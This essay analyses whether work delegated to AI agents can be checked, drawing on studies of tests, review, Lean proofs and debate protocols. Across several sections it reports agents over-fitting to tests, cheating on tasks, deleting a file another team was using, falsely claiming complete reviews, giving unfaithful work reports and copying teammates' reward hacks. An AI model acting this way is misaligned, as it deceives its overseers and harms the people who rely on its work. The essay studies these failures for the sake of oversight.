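Something similar may have happened when factories replaced artisans' workshops. In the 1890s, for its Hand and Machine Labor study, the US Department of Labor recorded every task involved in making more than 620 specific products, both by machine and by traditional hand methods. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) used the study to examine how tasks moved from hand to machine production.

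Atack, Margo and Rhode (2020) calculated in *‘Mechanization Takes Command’* that production tasks took 85% less time under the machine methods. The name "machine methods" is slightly misleading, because the later version of the paper, *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022), found that factories had mechanised only about half of their operations, and that steam and other inanimate power explained only a quarter to a third of the productivity gain. Other changes in how factories worked must account for much of the rest. A finer division of labour is an obvious candidate, so dividing work may have raised productivity even where no machine took over.

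These figures don't show whether manufacturers mechanised work that was already divided. A shoemaking firm might have divided the work among many workers and later found machines for some of the smaller tasks, or it might have bought a machine and then divided the remaining work around it. The resulting factory could be the same either way. Because the survey compares a hand method with a machine method for each product, even a strong link between subdivided tasks and mechanised ones wouldn't show which came first.

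Researchers could avoid this problem by recording how work is divided before AI agents take it over. They could reasonably start with the documented business processes that Demirer and colleagues used, which already list the steps in order. They would still have to find out which steps depend on which, and check a few years later which steps agents had taken over.

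## Is a specified piece of work safe to accept once it passes its tests?

A couple asks an agent for a small program that works out how many tables they need if each table seats eight. They give it four examples to get right:

| Guests | 8 | 15 | 22 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The agent's program divides the number of guests by eight and rounds to the nearest whole number. It passes all four tests, but for 81 guests it gives ten tables, which leaves one person without a seat. The program is wrong whenever one, two or three guests are left over after filling as many tables as possible, which happens for three in every eight guest numbers.

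Tests are a partial specification because they define what a program must do only in the listed cases. A test for 81 guests would have caught this mistake, but no test of the program would reveal that the tables near the band seat only six, because that fact is outside the program. If modular work is easier to check because people can test it at its interface, the size of that advantage depends on how much the tests leave out.

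### Error, over-fitting, cheating and false reports

Work can pass its tests and still be bad for several reasons, which call for different checks:

| Problem | In the example | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent believes that rounding to the nearest number is correct | More varied tests, chosen by somebody else |
| Over-fitting | The agent adjusts the program until the four listed answers come out right | Tests that the agent couldn't use while working |
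| Cheating | The agent edits the tests so that any program passes | A protected copy of the tests and a record of the agent's actions |
| False reporting | The agent says it tried every number up to 200 but tried only four | Comparing the report with the record |

Adding tests is a good way to catch honest mistakes, but it does little against an agent that can edit the tests. A false report can do harm earlier, because people who believe it may decide they don't need more tests.

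The categories overlap in practice. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, which covers cheating and arguably some over-fitting. Efroni also warns that both people and language models can be unreliable at detecting it.

### Agents that rely on their own tests

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how often agents hand over mistakes they haven't noticed. They built 280 sequences of 20 programming requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten agents worked through the sequences, starting each request with an empty conversation and whatever code the previous request had left. Hidden tests written by the projects' developers graded the work on every request, but the agents were not told the results.

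The agents typically submitted their work once their own tests passed, and those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. On average, 51% of the sequences ended with a program that passed all the hidden tests. The figure was 67% for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, and 39% for Opus 4.8.

Much of this is small risks adding up, as in a long AI chain, but mistakes also led to more mistakes. Opus 5 succeeded on 96% of requests when no earlier request had failed, and on 61% when three or more had. Harder projects could explain some of that difference, so Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents the same requests on the developers' own code. Failures were 9 to 19 percentage points more common on the broken code than on the developers' code.

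When agents' earlier work had passed the hidden tests, they built on it almost as successfully as on human code, with a difference of under four points for every model. This is encouraging for anyone who delegates a series of modules, provided that somebody checks each module before the next one depends on it. Even a crude check helped. Agents completed 59% of the sequences when they received a message saying only that verification had failed and had one chance to make repairs. With these repairs, however, a working feature broke along the way in 3 to 9% more of the sequences.

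The agents couldn't do this check for one another. When Cuadron and Gupta asked them whether a finished piece of code was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time, little better than guessing.

### A library that nothing used

Hidden tests protect less against over-fitting if the agent can run them as often as it likes. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library (a module that other programs use) for a different web framework. The library couldn't display anything by itself, so the 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use it. The agents could never read the tests, but in 12 of the 18 runs they could run them and see the names of the ones that failed.

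In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 11 of the other 12 runs, the agent used the tests and passed at least 221. But in seven of those 11, the agent had written some of the main features, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version of them was missing or unused. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", then declared the library complete although it had no working code for sorting, selecting or resizing.

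The request was for a module, in this case a library, but tests at its interface couldn't show whether the library or the page implemented the features. Ma and colleagues checked this by replacing the library's features with code that did nothing and rerunning the tests. In one run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the page can't have been using the library to resize anything. In another, 12 of the 29 failed, as one would expect if the page had been using the library. Anyone who receives a module from an agent could run the same check without reading much code.

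Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because the tests were fair and the agents didn't tamper with them. They leave open whether the agents knew they were neglecting the library. Withholding the tests isn't clearly better, since agents without them left 33 to 74 behaviours unfinished. It seems more sensible to let the agent use some of the tests, keep others back, and check separately that the requested part exists and does something. All 18 runs concern one task, so they show that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

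### Cheating depends heavily on the model

The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

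The order of the best models means little, because the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. So passing the same tests on the same module can be fairly good evidence that the work is safe to accept when one model did it, and poor evidence when another did. This is a problem for the strongest claim about modularity, that people can judge whether a job is safe to delegate from little more than its coupling.

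Some of the cheating did harm outside the task. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent would have passed a test that measured free space, and outcome control in outsourcing can miss this kind of harm too.

Asking the agent afterwards is not a reliable remedy. The UK's AI Security Institute examined five models, and all of them took banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked about the shortcuts, the models called them wrong less than half the time. The institute used a language model to search the agents' records for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as minimums because that model may miss some cases.

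Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When agents instead saw an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated.

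A shared record creates a hidden dependency between agents whose tasks are otherwise separate. If ten agents each write a module and all read the same record, one bad example in it can affect all ten modules. When a cheat is rejected, removing it from the record as well seems a sensible precaution.

### Reports of work that didn't happen

People often read an agent's final report instead of the work itself. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared such reports with records of what the agents did. The researchers asked agents based on 12 different models to review collections of files, for example to look for security problems in a billing service. Every collection fit in the model's context. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file.

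By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. Their reports were misleading in 80% of those incomplete reviews. Agents claimed outright that the review was complete in 53% of the incomplete reviews, and didn't mention the gap in another 28%.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could measure how much the unread files mattered:

| The agent | Planted defects missed |
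|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 42% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 77% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but they warned readers to check the work again, which readers who believed a false claim of completeness would have had no reason to do.

Dividing the review among subagents led agents to read more files but didn't make their reports more honest. When Smyth and colleagues required subagents, some reviews were still incomplete, and the agents didn't disclose this in 83% to 100% of those cases, depending on the model. The rates are probably lower in everyday work, because the scenarios were designed to demand thorough reading after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The problem is fairly easy to remedy, though, since a program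 can list which files an agent opened.

A report can also be wrong about the effect of work that the agent did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the search page requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default, so the user would have seen no more than before. A test of the service alone would have passed, and the agent's claim was false only because of how the search page used the service.

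### Passing the tests and fitting the project

In software projects, *maintainers* review proposed changes, known as *pull requests*, and accept those that fit the project. The research group METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

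Maintainers can disagree about good work, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore counts an acceptance rate of 34%, for example, as 50% of the human standard. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers reviewed their changes than when tests were used.

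The maintainers' reasons concern either the work itself or how it fits the surrounding system. Some changes didn't solve the problem, so the tests were incomplete even at the interface. Others solved it but broke other code, which usually indicates a dependency that the tests didn't cover. Still others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Such standards resemble the "design rules" that all modules must follow, and a test of one module's behaviour rarely checks them.

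Better test scores didn't always bring more acceptable work. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes that maintainers accepted barely rose. Many changes that would have failed the tests with the older model passed with the newer one, but maintainers rejected them for poor quality.

Most SWE-bench Verified problems need only small repairs, so even small, well-tested changes weren't safe to accept automatically. However, the newest model METR tested dates from September 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer normally would. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. There is some evidence that newer models still had trouble in mid-2026. AI Beat (2026) reports that on FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to test whether code is good enough to merge, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 52% of a set of 150 tasks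 and 13% of the 50 hardest.

### What a flat reversion rate can miss

Human review is the obvious protection against these failures, but people have limited time for it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

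Review changed a great deal over the same period:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later *reverted*, or undid, didn't rise. That is reassuring about sudden, obvious failures, because if the company had been accepting a lot of broken code, somebody would probably have had to remove it.

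The number of reversions can grow even when the reversion rate stays flat or falls. He and colleagues estimate that reversions per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8, so the share of pull requests that were reversions fell by about a fifth. Developers can also repair a faulty change without reverting it. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones from AI. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, though the researchers could match changes only by repository, not by file.

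Reversion rates may be especially misleading as a measure of faults in tightly coupled code. A developer can revert a faulty change if nothing depends on it, but if twenty later changes rely on it, reverting it would break them too, so the developer will probably patch it instead. Tightly coupled code could therefore have a low reversion rate even if it has many faults.

The flat reversion rate is also better evidence about the company's newer software than about its old core. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Finally, people can revert faulty code only after someone notices the fault, and they were reading less of the code. He and his colleagues accept that reversions do not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

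### Are small, isolated changes easier to review?

If modular work is easier to check, reviewers should find more of the faults in a change confined to one module than in a change of similar difficulty that affects many. Neither METR nor He and colleagues tested this. He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines while human review became thinner, but they didn't count the faults that reviewers found or missed.

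The experiment by Smyth and colleagues offers some indirect evidence, at least about AI reviewers. It used planted defects that a reviewer could identify only by seeing particular lines, sometimes in several files. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had seen all the necessary lines, and 2% when they hadn't. They also read the smallest share of the material in the two scenarios with the most text. The agents were evidently much better at recognising a problem than at reading everything they needed to find it. These results are a good reason to expect smaller reviews to work better, although the agents that read more may also have been more careful in other ways.

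The 2% is also a reason for caution about reviewing modules in isolation, because the evidence of a fault may be split between two of them. To test this directly, researchers could plant some faults inside a single module and others that appear only when two modules are compared, then ask people to review the modules separately and together. People reviewing modules separately should do well on the faults inside a module, but how many of the other faults they would miss matters more for delegation.

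## Can tightly coupled work be checked anyway?

A fault between two modules can still show up when everything runs together. If the caterer and the band had tried out their equipment at the same time the day before the wedding, they would have discovered the problem with the marquee's power supply without anyone having to foresee it. Testing the whole result is therefore the obvious way to check work that nobody can divide. Where no such test exists, people can try to break the question of whether the work is right into smaller questions.

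### A compiler and the Linux kernel

A *compiler* translates a program that people can read into instructions that a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 of Anthropic's Claude agents wrote one for the programming language C. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. With no main agent dividing the job, each agent picked a problem, claimed it by writing a small file that the others could see, and merged its solution into the shared code.

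This went well while there were many separate tests to pass. Each agent took a different failing test, and later a different program to compile, such as the database SQLite. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system. Carlini calls this "one giant task", because the kernel either works or doesn't. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so using sixteen agents didn't help.

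Carlini's solution used GCC, a compiler that already handled the kernel correctly. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program could switch some of those files to GCC and try again, which narrowed the search.

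Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler gets ten of them wrong. Compiling everything with the new compiler will fail until the agents have fixed all ten. But a random set of 100 files contains one faulty file on average, and different sets contain different ones, so the agents can work on different bugs. An agent whose set contains one faulty file can find it in about seven tries by halving the set each time.

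Some pairs of files failed together although each worked without the other. A kernel of 1,000 files has 499,500 pairs, too many to try one at a time. Carlini found the failing pairs with *delta debugging*, which starts from a combination that fails and keeps removing parts until only the cause is left.

GCC helped mainly by replacing a single test result for the whole kernel with separate results for parts of it. This was possible only because the kernel was already divided into files that different compilers could handle separately. So this test of a whole result also relied on an existing division, though in the kernel rather than in the compiler the agents were writing.

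The test also covered only some of what a user would want from a compiler. Programs compiled with the agents' compiler run less efficiently than those from GCC even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off, but a kernel that starts slowly still passes. On x86 processors, one early stage of starting Linux requires code of at most 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that stage instead. Carlini reported this, but a client who only watched the machine start would have had no reason to suspect it.

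A reference like GCC exists only if somebody has already done the job, so a company building something new has nothing to compare it with. But companies often want an existing program in a new language or on a new system, and then the old program can serve as the test oracle. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review of the agents' code by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who thinks that rewriting and translating software are becoming natural work for AI.

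### Seventeen million lines that nobody has to read

Computer-checked proof is a stronger case, because it needs no earlier solution. Mathematical proofs are about as tightly coupled as work gets, since one false step can invalidate everything that depends on it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and three have already been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step.

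On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how closely the number of primes follows its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

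The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. They had to establish four things:

| What has to be true | How people established it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis | It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
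| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output |
| The code proves that statement and not a different one | Two independent programs compared them |
| Every step is valid | Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

None of this required anyone to follow the argument. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so they can't have tailored it to the proof.

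Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran much the same checks on both versions, and both passed. The statements were identical, so the part people needed to read had not changed.

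Coupling does little harm here because Lean makes every dependency explicit. Each step has to name the results it uses, and a program can trace these back to the axioms, or unproved assumptions, they rest on. Rubinstein's check found only Lean's three standard axioms. So, unlike a marquee, a Lean proof can have millions of dependencies without any latent ones.

### What people still have to trust

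The reader of a checked proof still has to trust the statement, the definitions it uses and the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The claim is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

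That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. It is worse to accidentally write a statement that is trivially true. For example, a theorem about numbers that are both zero and greater than zero is true because there are no such numbers, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. The refund agent whose contract assumed a working policy service could pass its checks for the same reason.

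Checking a statement can mean reading a lot of definitions. The Xena blog gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The company Axiom's AI system has proved the classification in Lean, but the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof works. Lean code can also lack a matching statement. Of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

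The checker is a program and can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless somebody told it to. In response to the worry, he wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. People ran con-leche and other checkers on a plain export of the Riemann proof, which any malicious code in the original files couldn't affect.

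All this still requires much less trust than accepting 17 million lines on their author's word. The trust required also doesn't grow with the length of the proof, so a proof ten times as long would need more computing time but no more human reading.

### Accepting a result without understanding it

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof before they understood it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still incomplete. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code contains complete proofs, but turning them into an explanation is a separate job.

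Whether this matters depends on what the client wants to do next. A client who only needs to know that the theorem is true can use it immediately, but one who wants to apply the method to another problem, or to tell which of its ideas are important, has to understand the method or ask an AI agent again. Similarly, a company could accept the compiler because it compiles the kernel, and then find that nobody on its staff can change it. Carlini's agents had trouble changing it themselves, and new features frequently broke old ones. A test oracle can therefore let a client check the work while doing very little to help the client correct it, which is also part of oversight.

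### Why most jobs have no such test

A test oracle can settle whether work is acceptable only if someone can state exactly what counts as correct, that standard covers everything that matters, and a program can check whether the work meets it. Mathematics is unusual because, for many purposes, a theorem with a valid proof is all that anyone asked for.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more typical job, in which an AI agent does a research project in the social sciences. The client supplies a question and perhaps some data, and the agent makes many decisions that could reasonably go several ways. The agent is also expected to follow unwritten rules. For example, it shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups of people and then build the paper around the most surprising one. A program can confirm that the published figure follows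 from the data, but a figure chosen in this way would pass the same check.

Other results can be tested, but only when it is too late to fix them. For example, a couple finds out whether their seating plan works at the wedding, which happens only once.

### Dividing the judgement

When no oracle exists, somebody has to judge the work, which may be too large or difficult for one person to assess. This is an instance of the problem of *scalable oversight*, or how to supervise AI systems that can do things their supervisors can't easily assess. Several proposed solutions divide the judgement into parts that a person can manage, even if the work itself is hard to divide.

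In *amplification*, which Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed in 2018, a person answers a hard question with help from AI systems that answer easier parts of it. For example, someone who hasn't read a long novel can judge a summary of it by comparing it with summaries of the chapters. Other people can check each chapter summary against its chapter, so nobody has to read the whole book. But if a broken clock in chapter 2 becomes important in chapter 30, the summary of chapter 2 may leave it out, because its writer had no way of knowing it would matter. Dividing the judgement can therefore hide a latent dependency, just as dividing the work can.

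*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei also proposed in 2018, relies on an opponent to find such connections. One AI system (the defender) argues for an answer, another (the critic) attacks it, and a human judge decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The defender shows step by step why the value is right. The critic disputes one step, which calls a library function, and says that the library behaves differently. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

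The critic in this example traced a dependency from the code under review into the system where the code would run. A reviewer who stayed inside one module wouldn't have examined that system. Debate therefore doesn't require modular work, as long as the critic knows where to look.

Debate can greatly reduce the judge's work. If each claim rests on ten smaller ones, there are a million claims six levels down, and the judge checks only one of them. The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited time could get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though it may need an extremely long time. But the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and so could always find the flaw in a false argument.

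### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution to it.

Their simplest example relies on fast tests that can show a very large number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose both debaters know from such a test that a number isn't prime, but one of them has to argue that it is. She claims that it has no factor below a certain size and no factor above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but her opponent can't tell which without finding a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for large enough numbers. If he picks one of the claims anyway,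 she splits that range in two and makes the same kind of claim about each half.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the judge could learn that factoring is hard. Their method for ordinary questions is more worrying. The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and supports her answer, then repeats this with other claims. After enough rounds, she has probably assumed several false claims without knowing which ones are false. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

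Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which have to be right, and one is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the error, and a judge who checks ten different steps has a 10% chance. To be 95% sure of finding it, the judge has to check 95 steps. Finding no error in ten steps is also weak evidence that the argument has none. A judge who initially thought there was a 50% chance of an error should only lower that to about 47%.

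An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical, because every step passes instead of 99 out of 100. An honest critic would also say the same thing about both arguments, that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive many of them. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

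Writing out the entire argument for a program to check would avoid the problem, but this isn't always possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can follow may be far too long for the AI system to produce, even when the system's own route to the answer is short. Similarly, an experienced physicist can be sure of an answer because of concepts that would take years to teach the judge.

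### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the error. In *prover-estimator debate*, one AI system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover earns a reward in proportion to how far off the estimator was, but only if the prover named the right direction.

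This removes the advantage of hiding an error where nobody can find it. In the argument with 100 steps, the estimator can assign each step a 99% chance of being right and also state that exactly one is wrong. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the error is can't find a probability to attack, and the estimator has already marked the conclusion as false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find such probabilities without much more computing power than the prover has. The guarantee holds on average over many questions. Each extra claim in a round can multiply the estimator's work by up to eight, so the prover has to split its answer into a few pieces at a time.

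The same argument is also a problem for an honest prover. If all 100 steps are right, an estimator who gives each of them 99% is wrong by only one percentage point per step. The prover gains almost nothing by pointing this out, even though the estimator's conclusion is completely wrong. Because the protocol can't distinguish the honest prover from the dishonest one, it rejects both.

For true answers to win, the argument must therefore be *stable*. Suppose each smaller claim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, however the errors may be connected. The argument is ρ-stable if

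chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

In the 100-step argument, one randomly placed error makes ε 1% and always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are.

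| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds an error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all of which must be right | 1 | 1% |
| A majority of 99 papers, of which 50 agree | 1 | 2% |
| A majority of 99 papers, of which 66 agree | 17 | 26% |

The last column assumes that the judge checks only steps or papers that supposedly support the conclusion. With 66 papers in agreement, ten checks would find an error about 95% of the time.

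An argument can be modular without being stable. Even if a different person could check each of the 100 steps without knowing about the rest, the argument would still have a ρ of 100, because every step is necessary. The same is true of most programs and of Hora's watches, where one bad subassembly stops the whole watch. Dividing work into modules makes each check easier, but it doesn't reduce the number of checks unless the result can survive a few bad modules. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one test.

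An unstable argument that is false still loses the debate, so a mistake about stability reduces usefulness but not safety. The loss of usefulness could be large, because mathematical proofs and a lot of careful engineering are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that future systems might require a Lean proof for claims that depend on every step and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Neither method would cover work that depends on every step but that nobody can express in Lean.

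The paper's first version had a hidden flaw of its own. A mistake in the definition of stability made the main theorem wrong, and the corrected version of July 2026 credits three later co-authors with finding and fixing the mistake.

### A limit on what debate can do

Li, Xun and Chen then published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in October 2026. The defender breaks the answer into smaller claims and says which are true. The critic can object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the defender loses. Otherwise the critic picks one claim at random, and they repeat the process with it.

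The critic gives each claim a weight, which determines how likely it is to pick that claim. It makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of claims whose failure would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. That smallest sum equals ρ. With 66 of 99 papers in agreement, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the sum is a little under 4. With 100 necessary steps, each gets a weight of 1, and the sum is 100.

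If the defender's answer is false, the false claims must form one of these sets, so their combined weight is at least 1 out of a total of ρ, and the critic picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the chance of catching the defender is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions would catch a false answer 95% of the time. By comparison, if every claim rested on 99 others, checking everything at the bottom of those three levels would take 970,299 judgements.

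This improves on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and because honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The critic also doesn't need to know which claims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them.

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if asking people is its only source of information about human judgement. Any such protocol will need a number of judgements roughly in proportion to the number of necessary steps in the argument. Lean avoids this limit because a program can check each step without a person, so the number of steps hardly matters. But the limit is a serious obstacle for tightly coupled work that needs human judgement at every step.

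*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI systems are mainly better than people at computation. It argues that their advantage more likely comes from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. Barnes and Christiano had a similar concern, since an answer that comes from experience may not have steps to examine.

### What happens when people and models judge debates

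The largest recent study tests a much simpler kind of debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few of them would know about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The share of people who chose the right answer rose from 41% before the debate to 58% afterwards. It did not improve under *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argued for one answer and people could ask it questions (51% before and 49% after).

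There were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 50%. People started below that because the study was set up so that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. A score of 58% is a real improvement for them, but it is far from a reliable check. Combining the answers of groups of people in a weighted vote did better, at 65%.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. This matters because a cheaper model would have to judge the debates if agents produced more work than people had time to judge.

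Earlier experiments are also less encouraging than they first appear. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most of the positive results come from settings in which the judge wasn't allowed to see the reference material. A debater can help such a judge by quoting from it, but a client who delegates work to an agent can usually open the files. Debate also seems to get harder as the gap in ability widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

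Debate may be more useful for training models than for checking individual pieces of work. Carro and colleagues mention two 2026 studies of training with debate. In one, models became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback.

None of these experiments tested debate on a large piece of interwoven work, such as a change affecting 65 files. A good test would take a program with a known fault that appears only when several modules interact, and compare reviewers who have a critic's help with reviewers who don't. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production, and no research on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI-written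 code and experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept an AI system's answer usually hears only from that system. This arrangement, called consultancy, didn't help the people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues.

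## Can work be made modular in order to delegate it?

If nobody can test or judge a tightly coupled job as a whole, people can try to divide it into modules before delegating it. Netscape did something similar with its Mozilla web browser after open-source developers rejected the code as too complex. A Netscape team redesigned the code to be more modular while still doing the same things. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006) used dependency matrices to track the change.

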